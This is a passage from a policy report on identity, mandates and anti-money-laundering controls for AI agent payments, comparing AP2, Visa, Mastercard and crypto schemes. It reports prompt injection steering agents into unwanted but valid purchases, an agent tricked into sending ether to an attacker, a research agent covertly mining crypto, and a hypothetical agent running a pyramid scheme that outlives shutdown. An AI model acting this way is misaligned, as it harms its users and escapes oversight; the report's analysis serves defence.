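Checking every payment instead would cost too much unless firms can automate nearly all of the work. If one check in 200 needed an employee's attention and each of those cost $5 (both figures are invented), the average cost would be 2.5 cents per payment. That is nearly 8% of a 32-cent purchase but a negligible part of a $5,000 transfer.

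#### Bundles, vouchers and references

Payment systems for agents already reduce costs by settling many purchases at once. Mao and colleagues describe one such system, the Machine Payments Protocol, developed by the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo. A buyer can lock up money at the start of a session and then sign a voucher off the blockchain for each purchase. The blockchain needs to record only the deposit and the final settlement, so a thousand small purchases may leave no separate entries on it.

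FATF has rules for comparable arrangements between financial institutions. If two institutions offset their customers' payments and settle the difference, the settlement needs no customer details, but every underlying payment still does. For a batch from one payer to many recipients, the payment message may carry only the payer's account number or a reference, as long as an accompanying file has the full details of each transfer. A firm that ran an agent's account could in principle send one such file a day. The Wolfsberg Group asks FATF to add that the file and the payment must remain reliably linked when they travel separately, because investigators could otherwise have a total without being able to identify the payments in it.

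Some payment system operators offer a more radical change, in which they store the payer's and payee's details and the message carries only a reference, or token, to the stored record. FATF has also asked how firms could then still screen for sanctions, monitor transactions, check that the recipient's name matches the account and report suspicions. Tokens would suit agent payments better than the current format, because a short reference could fit into a web request, the seller needn't see the researcher's name, and the same record could serve thousands of purchases.

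It would also make the operator of the store essential to every investigation. FATF's standards don't apply directly to operators of payment systems, and the Wolfsberg Group already complains that banks depend on infrastructure they don't control. A law would have to specify who may run such a store, who may look inside it and how long it keeps each record. Some firm would also have to check the researcher's identity before the reference could lead to a reliable record. No firm has that duty today if she set up the wallet herself.

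## Will proofs of an agent's identity and authority work across payment systems?

Payment and AI companies have acted before any law said who must identify the researcher. Online shops want to know whether a program at their checkout is a customer's agent or a hostile bot, and card networks want evidence for disputes over purchases that no person clicked on. Since 2025, several groups have published ways for an agent to prove whom it acts for and what it may buy. Most use digital signatures, which any seller's computer can check, but the seller still has to decide whose signatures to trust. Crypto exchanges had the same problem with firms outside their own messaging networks.

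### What a useful record would contain

A Travel Rule message names the parties to a payment but does not include the agent's permission to make it. That permission can be set out in a mandate, a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that, besides the parties, markets need to know the agent's mandate, which seller it chose and whether that seller delivered.

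In *Provable Compliance*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually detailed record of an agent's authority. They work for ChainIT, which builds systems of this kind. The record names the principal, the agent, the permitted purpose, and the sellers and types of transaction allowed. It sets the limits per payment and in total, the period, and the point at which a person must approve. It also covers whether the agent may pass its authority on and what cancels the permission.

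ChainIT keeps the agent's registration in a separate record, because knowing which company runs an agent doesn't reveal what a particular customer allowed it to do. Many "know-your-agent" proposals, named after banks' know-your-customer checks, try to connect the two. Visa's version links an authenticated person or business to the agent, the credential it pays with and the limits on its authority, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*. Skyfire, a payment service for agents, ties agents' identities to a directory of services they can buy, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

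### One mandate, from permission to receipt

Anyone who has a signer's public key can check that the holder of the matching secret key signed a particular text. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing one character of the text gives a different code. If each signed record includes the hash of the one before it, a record swapped later won't match the hash in the next record.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works this way. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes open mandates, which set limits in advance, from closed mandates, which approve one exact purchase. Each kind comes as a pair, with one mandate for the goods and another for the money. If the researcher told her agent to buy rainfall data for up to $20 before Friday, the open pair could contain these entries:

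| Entry | In the researcher's mandate |
|---|---|
| Principal | A credential from her bank or another issuer, or the signature of the company that provides the agent |
| Agent | The agent's public key |
| Goods | Product codes of the datasets she would accept |
| Sellers | Names and websites of the sellers she would accept |
| Limit | 2,000 US cents |
| Deadline | Payment by Thursday night, when the mandate also expires |
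| Purpose | No standard entry |

The agent drafts these mandates from her request. A screen run by ordinary code, not an AI model, then shows her the contents, which she approves, for example with her fingerprint. The mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied one couldn't use it without the agent's secret key.

When the agent finds the $4 dataset, the seller signs an offer stating the file and the price. The agent signs a closed mandate for the goods and another for the money, both containing the hash of the offer. The agent sends the money mandates to the firm that holds her payment details, such as a digital wallet. That firm checks the signatures and compares $4 with the limit before it releases a payment token. The seller checks the goods mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase. The seller and the processor then return signed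 receipts containing the hashes of the closed mandates.

If somebody changed the price to $14 on the way, the seller's signature would no longer match the offer, even though $14 is within the limit.

#### What the mandate can't express

The researcher asked for a suitable dataset, but AP2's standard entry for goods needs product codes. The agent could search first and list the candidates, or it could leave the entry out, in which case the mandate would limit only the money and perhaps the seller. Developers can also define a new type of limit, such as "any rainfall dataset", but a seller whose software doesn't support the new type has to treat the check as failed.

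The $20 limit applies to each payment. A mandate normally covers one purchase, and a mandate for several would need a separate budget entry. Whoever checks the mandate would then have to add up the earlier payments. If three firms supplied payment methods and each counted only its own payments, the agent could spend $60 before any of them noticed.

Programs could also misread the units of a spending limit. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limit per payment in cents but gives one example in dollars, and its example budget also appears to be in dollars. A program that read 2,000 cents as 2,000 dollars would let the agent spend 100 times what the researcher intended.

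The mandate doesn't have to contain the buyer's name. In one of AP2's examples, the credential shows the seller only the last four digits of a card, the card network and an identification code. An investigator would have to ask the credential's issuer for the name, as with an ordinary card payment.

### Who vouches for the agent?

AP2 allows two kinds of issuer. If the researcher's bank issues her credential, a seller that trusts the bank can accept mandates for any agent she uses. If the agent's provider signs for her instead, the seller has to trust that provider and every other provider whose agents it wants to serve. AP2 doesn't define how either issuer should check her identity.

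There is little evidence of how AP2 performs in real shops. Google's sample agents use mock payment firms, and Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026 in their survey of agent payment security. But other protocols have started to build on AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the whole purchase from basket to order, and its *AP2 Mandates* specifies where to put the two mandates. Google also provides sample code that combines mandates with x402 payments.

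#### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks began with a different problem, helping shops recognise agents. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, approved agents will sign their web requests, and the seller's main task is to check the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme works similarly. Both build on Web Bot Auth, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare for bots to identify themselves with signatures.

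Sellers can leave the checks to Cloudflare, and Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains the procedure. Cloudflare looks up the agent's public key in the network's directory and rejects the signature if it has expired or reuses a one-time code. It also checks whether the agent has declared that it is browsing or paying, then verifies the signature. American Express plans to use the same foundation.

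According to Visa, a firm that wants its agents in Visa's directory must become an approved participant, complete certification and security requirements, and register. Visa also issues card tokens for a particular agent and authenticates the customer's instruction with a passkey (a login stored on the user's device). In July 2026, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants, so the system has moved past demonstrations in controlled shops. The announcement covers only participating merchants.

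#### Other schemes

The Agentic Commerce Protocol comes from OpenAI and Stripe. As first published, it lets the agent's company send the customer's card details to a payment provider. The provider returns a token that works only at one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. The token itself enforces the limits, but the evidence that the customer agreed is mainly the record of her approval in the agent's app. (Virtuals, a blockchain platform, has an unrelated Agent Commerce Protocol.)

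In the ERC-8004 registry, an agent's owner can add a payment wallet only with a signature from that wallet, so an entry can reliably connect an agent to an address. The entry can also advertise that the agent accepts x402 payments. But Xiong and colleagues note that an owner can sell or transfer the entry, and that nobody verifies its links to entries on other blockchains.

An optional extension to x402 lets a wallet sign in to a site where it has already paid. This helps the seller recognise a returning customer but doesn't reveal who that customer is.

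| Scheme | Who issues the identity | Who can check it | Is there a verified person or firm behind it? | Does another scheme accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The issuer of the user's credential, or the agent's provider | Sellers and payment firms that trust the issuer or provider | It depends on the issuer | The Universal Commerce Protocol carries its mandates |
| Visa | Visa | Sellers, or services such as Cloudflare, using Visa's directory | Yes, an approved agent company and a cardholder | Mastercard uses the same signing method but its own directory |
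| Mastercard | Mastercard | The same, using Mastercard's directory | Yes, a registered agent company and a cardholder | Visa uses the same signing method but its own directory |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment provider, through its token | The payment provider | Usually a cardholder | Visa says its protocol will complement it |
| ERC-8004 | The agent's owner | Anyone | No | Entries can advertise x402, but this proves nothing about the owner |
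| x402 | The wallet's owner | Anyone | No | AP2 has sample code for adding mandates |

Proofs that anyone can issue have no verified person or firm behind them, and proofs that lead to one depend on a company deciding whom to admit.

### Which Travel Rule problems return?

More than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. They included Mastercard and Coinbase, which each had a rival scheme. A firm that backs two protocols may help to connect them, or it may just want to be covered whichever one succeeds.

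There is also no shared directory. Suppose that 10,000 sellers want to deal with agents from 200 companies (invented figures). If every seller assessed every company itself, they would make two million decisions. If they all used one card network, each seller and agent company would connect once, for a total of 10,200 connections. Three networks with separate directories would need up to 30,600. That is far less work than two million decisions, but the duplication would still burden small firms. Visa (2026) has been piloting a single connection that it says works with any card network or protocol. This could remove much of the duplication, although Visa would then run the hub.

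Payment systems may also agree on a format before they agree on what its contents mean. Crypto firms settled on IVMS101 for names quite quickly and then couldn't deliver the messages. With agents, the difficulty will probably be interpreting the limits on what they may buy. A seller may verify a signature correctly and still not know what "any rainfall dataset" covers. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, warns that without coordination, protocols "will inevitably diverge" in how they represent consent. He has an interest in saying so, because FIDO hopes to do the coordinating, but the history of AP2 supports his warning. AP2 launched with separate mandates for intent, basket and payment, and by version 0.2 it had replaced them with the present pairs. Software must match a mandate's version label exactly, so a seller that updates late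 can't read newer types.

Privacy causes less trouble than it did for crypto exchanges, at least in AP2's design. The seller sees what the researcher bought, the payment firms see how she paid, and the shared hash lets an investigator match the two. Neither the seller nor the payment firms need her home address. But AP2 doesn't yet define an automatic way to request the other half of the record, so an investigator who starts with the bank still has to find a seller or agent company that kept its half. The agent's public key also creates a new risk, because sellers that compare records can link her purchases if the agent uses the same key everywhere.

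#### What may go better this time

An exchange often has to guess which firm controls a blockchain address. But an agent is already connected to the seller's website when it pays, so it knows where to send the proof. The proof also can't arrive late, because under AP2 the payment firm must check the mandate before it releases a token.

Shops already have contracts with the big card networks, usually through a bank or payment processor, and many get their security from a few companies such as Cloudflare. A few firms could therefore reach most online shops. Crypto exchanges, by contrast, joined new networks that had only a few members at first. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports Visa's claim that its protocol needs no new code, although merchants may have to connect to Visa's developer centre.

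The rivals are also working on standards together. In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a format it had developed with Google for proving what a user approved. FIDO Alliance (2026) put the work on payments in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. A second group, on how users delegate actions to agents, has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, observes that the gift also keeps Google deeply involved in the field. That seems right, but the standard could still be useful, and the companies that would have to accept each other's proofs are at least writing the rules together. Passkeys are an encouraging precedent but an easier case, because a website only has to know that the right person is logging in, not what she has allowed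 a program to buy.

Incompatibility could also harm customers less with agent payments than under the Travel Rule. When an exchange can't share customers' names with the other exchange, it may refuse the transfer. Under AP2, a seller that can't interpret a limit can ask the researcher to approve the purchase directly, and one that doesn't support mandates can send her to its ordinary checkout, either of which takes her about a minute. Neither option helps an agent that works overnight or makes thousands of 32-cent payments, so the smallest payments may go through without any mandate.

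### Observations that would test these predictions

| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent companies still register with each card network separately | Visa and Mastercard require separate approvals | One registration is valid with both |
| Firms agree on signatures before they agree on limits | Sellers accept the signatures but often reject mandates with unfamiliar limits | Software from unrelated firms handles the same mandates correctly in published tests |
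| Card and blockchain identities stay apart | Card networks don't accept wallet signatures or registry entries as proof of identity | A card network accepts them, or large x402 facilitators require a mandate from an identified user |
| Finding the other party is rarely the obstacle | Most failures involve limits, versions or missing mandates | Most failures involve missing keys or sellers the agent can't identify |
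| Investigators have to ask several firms about one purchase | Banks and sellers still hold separate halves of the record | One request retrieves both halves |

The prediction about separate registration is probably the safest, because each network has already built its own directory, and keeping it gives the network some control over agent companies. The prediction about limits is harder to judge, since it depends on how much FIDO's members agree to standardise, and the April announcement gave no completion date. Networks and payment processors have the rejection figures that would show whether it was right. If they don't publish them, outsiders may only be able to count members and announcements, much as FATF counts laws without knowing how many transfers arrive with complete names.

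### A valid signature on a purchase nobody wanted

If all of this works and every seller can read every mandate, the signatures will prove that the researcher gave permission and that something with the agent's key used it. They won't prove that the agent understood her or that nobody deceived it. Zhang and colleagues list "misuse under valid authorization" among the main unsolved problems of agent payments.

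| What happens | Do the checks stop it? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $40 | Yes | A rejected mandate |
| A misleading page persuades the agent to pay $19 for useless data from an approved seller | No | A valid purchase |
| The agent drafts the limit as $200, and she approves without reading | No, up to $200 | Her approval of $200 |
| A thief takes the agent's key and buys from an approved seller | No, until the mandate expires or the firms see that the agent has used it up | A purchase that looks like the agent's own |

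AP2's designers accept much of the objection. They assume that prompt injection, in which text an agent reads changes what it does, can't feasibly be prevented, so they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code to make the checks. They reply that a deceived agent may choose badly, but the mandate limits the worst case.

The reply is convincing when only one customer's money is at risk, since the researcher can lose at most $20 on a single purchase if the firms enforce the limit. But a deception that works on 100,000 agents at $19 each brings in $1.9 million, and each victim may think the loss too small to report. The limit also does little to stop harmful purchases, such as a $4 list of stolen passwords. A list of approved sellers would help more with those, but it would limit the agent's freedom to find new sellers.

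Even the limit on spending depends partly on the agent's own software. AP2 forbids an agent from using the same single-purchase mandate twice unless the first attempt was rejected. Payment firms may refuse a second use, but the specification doesn't require them to. If the code that guards the agent's key is faulty and the firms don't check, a hijacked agent could spend the $20 more than once.

Published security research on these schemes supports the same conclusion. Mao and colleagues identified 12 routes by which a failure in one part of an agent payment system can cause harm in another, such as manipulated instructions leading to a payment the user never wanted. They consider some routes more speculative because few studies have demonstrated them. Xiong and colleagues reported the cheap fake ratings in the ERC-8004 registry to the Ethereum team that proposed the standard, included the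 team's feedback in their paper and recommended changes for the next version. Signatures didn't prevent these problems or the facilitator flaws that Wang and colleagues found, because a signature shows who signed a record, not whether its contents are true.

A signature has never proved that a person understood a purchase. Banks process payments from customers whom fraudsters have deceived, and sort out who is responsible later. Mandates could make it easier to assign responsibility. If a payment broke the mandate's limits, the firm that let it through would need to explain why. If it stayed within them, the dispute is between the researcher, the company that provides the agent and the seller. AP2's designers hope that card networks will use this evidence to write liability rules, but the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss.

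Settling the remaining disputes depends on the agent's logs. AP2 keeps the user's conversation with the agent private, so the logs normally stay with the company that runs the agent, which may be the party at fault. AP2 also lets one company fill every role, from drafting the mandate to processing the payment, and then the signed records are mostly that company's own account of what happened. Unlike the US rules for bank transfers, the specification doesn't say how long to keep them.

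## Which controls could limit misuse of agent payments, and whom would they shut out?

A mandate protects the researcher from her own agent, but it doesn't stop a criminal, who writes his own mandate and sets whatever limit he likes. Other controls have to cover that case, and some work by turning customers away.

### What agents have done so far

Many claims about AI agents and payment crime are forecasts. The table separates them from documented cases, which come from FATF's July 2026 update on crypto and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025).

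| Misuse | Documented | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Scammers used deepfake job interviews to get into victims' wallets and stole more than $1 million | Agents find and exploit flaws in smart contracts |
| Laundering through many small transfers | Terrorist groups split their funds and keep changing addresses | AI plans the route and moves the money |
| Sanctions evasion | Networks move money through offshore brokers and stablecoins | AI makes such networks faster and harder to trace |
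| Agents that are deceived or exceed their permission | One agent sent $100,000 of ether to an attacker, and another gave away $450,000 by mistake | An agent commits fraud to reach its goal, and nobody can stop it |

FATF's update has one paragraph on AI. In its only documented case, the job scam, AI helped criminals fool people, but FATF does not report that an agent made a payment. FATF's other points about AI describe what criminals "may" or "can" do. For example, FATF says open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, may help criminals bypass the safeguards of commercial AI services. Criminals who did this would also escape any payment control that exists only inside a commercial agent.

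The forecast about smart contracts has some support. Marino and Juels cite several research projects in which AI agents look for and exploit such flaws.

In the two documented agent losses, the agent's own side lost the money. An attacker tricked the trading agent AIxbt into sending him ether, and the agent Lobstar Wilde lost money while trying to tip somebody $100 in a crypto token. In a third case, an agent that Alibaba researchers were developing began mining crypto through hidden network connections without being told to. These are anecdotes, but tests also suggest that agents often buy the wrong thing. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes a CNBC report on a Visa study of 22 AI models. The agents failed about 43% of their shopping runs. In more than half of those failures, or over a fifth of all runs, they bought a product that didn't meet the customer's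 requirements.

#### Is crypto a special danger in an agent's hands?

Marino and Juels argue that giving AI agents access to crypto is riskier than letting them pay through a bank. A bank can stop a payment, often reverse it, and say whose account it came from. On a blockchain, generally nobody can stop or reverse a payment, and an address has no name attached. Smart contracts also keep running after somebody shuts down the agent that published them. In the paper's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme that keeps attracting victims after the agent is shut down. A contract can also guarantee payment, so criminals could work for an agent they have no reason to trust.

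Marino and Juels acknowledge the best objection to their argument, which is that these properties have gaps. The gap is wide for today's agent payments because nearly all x402 money moves in USDC, which its issuer can freeze, and people usually need an exchange to get ordinary money. Marino and Juels respond that criminals can choose lax exchanges and that launderers still like stablecoins despite the freezes. Their argument is strong for agents that hold ether, as AIxbt did, or publish contracts, but much weaker for an agent with $20 of stablecoins to spend.

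Another objection is that these are old crypto crimes with a new perpetrator. Marino and Juels answer that agents operate at greater scale, make mistakes and can pursue harmful goals of their own. So far there is more public evidence of the mistakes than of the greater scale or the harmful goals.

### Who runs each control, and what it misses

| When it acts | Control | Who must run it | Misuse it would miss |
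|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment | Spending limit | The wallet provider or card issuer | Small payments from many wallets |
| Before payment | Approved payees | The principal, who writes the list, and the payment firm that enforces it | Fraud by an approved seller, or a criminal who approves his accomplices |
| Before payment | Human approval | The principal, through a bank's or wallet's app | Payments approved without reading, and crimes the person intends |
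| Before payment | Sanctions screening | The exchange, the facilitator or the stablecoin issuer | Addresses too new to be on a list |
| During payment | Rules in the wallet or token | Whoever writes and updates the smart contract | Payments by another route, and purchases that break no rule |
| After payment | Monitoring | Banks, exchanges, issuers and facilitators | Criminal agents that behave like honest ones |
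| After payment | Freezing | The stablecoin issuer, or an exchange that holds the money | Money that has already moved, and tokens nobody can freeze |
| After payment | Records | Agent companies, sellers and payment firms | Anything done by an operator who keeps no records |

The first three controls protect a principal from a bad agent, but the principal can usually loosen them, so someone else has to stop a principal who is a criminal.

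#### Before payment

A **spending limit** works even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. A $1,000 limit would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip, as long as ordinary code enforced the limit and the agent couldn't change it.

A list of **approved payees** would have stopped AIxbt's payment, unless the attacker could also edit the list. It suits a company that reorders from the same ten suppliers better than the researcher, who wanted her agent to find a seller she didn't know.

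Some banks and shops now want **human approval** of agents' payments, but this doesn't suit tiny payments. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and each takes ten seconds to approve, its user spends 33 minutes a day approving them and will probably stop reading the requests. Marino and Juels suggest asking for approval, perhaps with a fingerprint or face scan, only when a payment looks unusual. They also want research into how agents might deceive people into approving payments.

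**Sanctions screening** costs little per payment because software can do nearly all of it, and a facilitator can check addresses against a sanctions list without knowing any names. It works equally well for payments of 32 cents and $5,000. But the terrorist groups FATF describes change addresses often, so the list will usually be out of date.

#### During payment

*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes a way to build the checks into the payment itself. See and Tan (2026) work for Singapore's central bank and its digital development authority, though they write in their own names. In their system, the buyer's agent signs an authorisation much as it would for x402. A "compliance agent" then submits it to a smart contract that checks the payment against sanctions rules and a rule on the source of the buyer's money. The contract returns one of three results:

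- **Pass.** The money moves at once.
- **Fail.** The payment doesn't go through.
- **Pending.** Some evidence is missing, so the money stays where it is for now.

The contract records the result on the blockchain. Since fixed code makes the checks, a seller's agent can't talk its way past them.

Suppose a source-of-funds rule applies above $5,000 and a buyer's agent wants to make a hypothetical $8,000 purchase. The contract returns "pending", and the compliance agent proposes paying $5,000 now and putting the other $3,000 in escrow, where neither side can spend it. Once the buyer submits evidence of where the money came from, the compliance agent releases the rest. People often split payments at a threshold to evade a rule, but here the remainder stays locked until the buyer complies.

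See and Tan tested the design with two demonstrations, a payment that passed and one that went to escrow and then cleared. They published the code but report no figures for speed, cost or wrong decisions, and no trial against a hostile agent. The demonstrations show that the parts work together when everybody cooperates.

The design would still miss a good deal. It has no way to add up separate purchases, so a buyer could make two $4,000 purchases without showing any evidence. It also has no rule about what the money buys. Unless the token itself requires the checks, an agent can skip the contract and send the tokens directly. The paper also leaves open who would vouch for the buyer's evidence, which the system links to the buyer's identity on the blockchain. If that link were public, it would create the kind of permanent record that makes a leaked Travel Rule message revealing.

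Escrow can also protect buyers from sellers who don't deliver. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in March 2026, under which a contract holds the buyer's money until an evaluator accepts the work. Its proposers cited an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in payments made between agents on one platform without escrow. The evaluator may be an AI agent, and an attacker who controls it can release the money.

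#### After payment

Monitoring is difficult because criminal agents are presumably rare and honest ones look odd. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a facilitator watches a million wallets, of which 1,000 are used to launder money. Its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 900 launderers' wallets and 19,980 honest ones, so about 96% of the alerts are false. Blocking all 20,880 wallets is cheaper than investigating them.

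*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, describes AI agents operating inside customers' accounts at major US banks, some apparently taking actions their users hadn't asked for. One executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell an authorised agent from one that had broken in. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any "rogue" agents on its platforms.

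Freezing also depends on somebody noticing in time. Records can be checked later, but they don't return money by themselves. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US law presumes that a consumer who gives an agent the credentials to pay from a bank account has authorised what it does, even when it goes beyond what she intended. A log proving that the agent ignored a $20 limit she set might help her against the company that runs the agent, but not much against her bank.

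### Have firms refused agents?

The Travel Rule's rollout suggests that firms will refuse payments they can't cheaply check. In autumn 2026, several large US banks and shops refused agents, although no identification rule required them to.

Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Customers can still let certain data services read their accounts. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace what an agent has moved. It also warned customers that they may be responsible for what an agent does with their passwords, Keverenge (2026) reports in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and American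 Express has told customers that agents which sign in as them may stop working.

JPMorgan went further by blocking purchases that agents make with credit card numbers customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe uses a one-time virtual card to get agents' purchases accepted, but merchants say it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

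Shops disagree more than banks do about whether to allow AI agents. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), while Shopify welcomed Muse. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that Williams Sonoma will apparently allow only its own assistant, Olive. eBay's user agreement prohibits bots that place orders without human review. Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out.

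#### Why they refuse

Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes blocks for security, blocks by mistake and deliberate bans. Proof of an agent's identity would remove some of these blocks but not others.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Would proof of the agent's identity help? |
|---|---|---|
| The site mistakes the agent for a hostile bot | Walmart's checks caught Muse, although Walmart is Meta's partner | Yes |
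| The firm can't tell what the customer authorised | Banks that find agents using customers' passwords | Only together with proof of the customer's instructions |
| The firm expects to lose business | Amazon, and probably the banks in part | No |

Banks have a strong commercial motive to restrict agents. An agent could move a customer's idle money from a checking account, which pays 0.1% on average, to one that pays more than 3%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, nearly half the three banks' combined earnings. Security is also a real concern. JPMorgan's finance chief said some agents use shared passwords and read the screen to move money, according to a Ukrainian news summary, InternetUA's *Обмеження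 та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026). Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. The public evidence doesn't show which motive matters more.

Amazon's case is clearer, since it knew that Muse belonged to Meta and blocked it anyway. Its chief executive has said that the company expects to work with outside agents in time if the "value exchange" is right. Official studies of de-risking also pointed mainly to profitability as the reason.

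These refusals only partly support the exclusion prediction. They show that firms will turn away a whole class of software when they can't tell good agents from bad, but not what an identification rule would add, because there isn't one yet. Robinhood and Coinbase, by contrast, want customers to bring whichever agent they like, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. Agents also account for only 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, according to an estimate from the consultancy Bain that Slashdot quotes, which means few customers have lost much yet.

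Refusals can also make agents harder to trace, much as Maria's detour through her own wallet hides Daniel from her exchange. Amazon has accused the AI company Perplexity of concealing its shopping agent on Amazon's site. A federal appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity in August 2026, and the main dispute continues. According to The Verge, as cited in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026), Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that copied eBay's listings after eBay began blocking it. A buyer is probably more likely to meet a fraudster on a copied site than on eBay.

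### Who would lose access?

The documented refusals mostly involve well-known agents and their users, who can still shop by hand. Any effect of stricter identity checks on other groups is an inference, and none of the 2026 reports counts those groups.

**Small developers** would have to win approval from each bank, card network and large shop. Meta lost Amazon but has a partnership with Walmart. A developer with 50 users has little to offer either company, and vetting a small firm costs no less than vetting a large one.

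**Users of open-source agents** may have no company to try to get their agents approved. If the researcher runs free software on her own laptop, nobody can certify that she hasn't altered it. Her bank knows her well, but Visa's directory lists approved agents, not their users.

**People without documents** mostly can't get a bank account or card, so the banks' refusals change little for them. They would lose more if facilitators had to identify every payer on x402, which anybody with some stablecoins can use today without giving a name. It is unknown how many of them use it.

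**People in countries without the Travel Rule** could find that facilitators reject wallets funded by their local exchange, or that foreign sellers don't accept their bank's assurances. FATF already tells firms to be stricter with weakly supervised exchanges, so similar treatment of agent payments is plausible.

### Would tiered checks help?

Firms could ask for more proof as the amount and the risk increase, instead of identifying everybody or refusing doubtful cases. The first limit below is invented, and the second is FATF's threshold, applied here to a month's spending.

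| Spending from one wallet | What the payer must show | Who knows the payer's name |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 a month | Nothing, though the payment firm screens the addresses | Nobody |
| $50 to $1,000 a month | A credential from a bank or similar issuer that has checked the person | The issuer |
| Above $1,000 a month, or any payment to a high-risk seller | Full details, and approval of unusual payments | The issuer and the payment firm |

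The researcher could make the $4 purchase without giving a name, and a person without documents could still spend small sums. The middle tier would especially help open-source users and small developers, because the issuer vouches for the person and the software needs no approval. People would remain in the lowest tier if foreign sellers don't trust their banks, but that is better than being refused.

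The weak point is that one person can open many wallets. To move $100,000 a month under a $50 limit, a launderer needs 2,000 of them, and an agent could open and run them all. If a wallet costs k dollars to set up, allows L dollars a month and lasts T months, evading the limit costs

k ÷ (L × T)

for each dollar moved. With a $1 cost, a $50 limit and a life of 12 months, that is about 0.17%. The unlicensed broker in the earlier example charged 15%. To make the wallets equally expensive, each would have to cost $90, and no honest user would pay that to spend $50 a month.

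Price therefore can't protect the lowest tier, but checks on sellers could. If small anonymous payments could go only to sellers that a facilitator had identified, the launderer's 2,000 wallets would all have to pay sellers with verified names, and $100,000 arriving at a new shop in $50 payments would look strange. The card system divides the work in a similar way, and there are fewer sellers than buyers to check. But the rule would shut out small sellers without documents, and a seller of stolen passwords could still avoid it by running its own facilitator.

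Value alone is also a poor guide to harm, as the $4 password list shows. Controls have to consider risk too, but some of the best signals of risk are hard to observe. It would make sense to ask more of an agent that pays without a person checking than of one that must refer exceptions to a person. A seller or facilitator sees the same signature from both, so it would have to rely on the principal's bank or the agent's company to tell it which kind of agent is paying.

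Firms would also need a reason to offer the lower tiers. If a supervisor may punish an exchange for one misused $50 wallet, refusing all such wallets still costs the exchange less.

Tiers would not stop companies from refusing agents for commercial reasons. Amazon would have the same reasons to keep Muse out even if every payment carried a perfect credential. Competition may lead Amazon to reconsider, since Meta says a quarter of Muse's 10 million users already shop through an agent, and they can go to Walmart. Legislators could also require access. The software vendor OvationCXM describes a draft US bill that would make platforms with 50 million or more users open their interfaces to outside agents.
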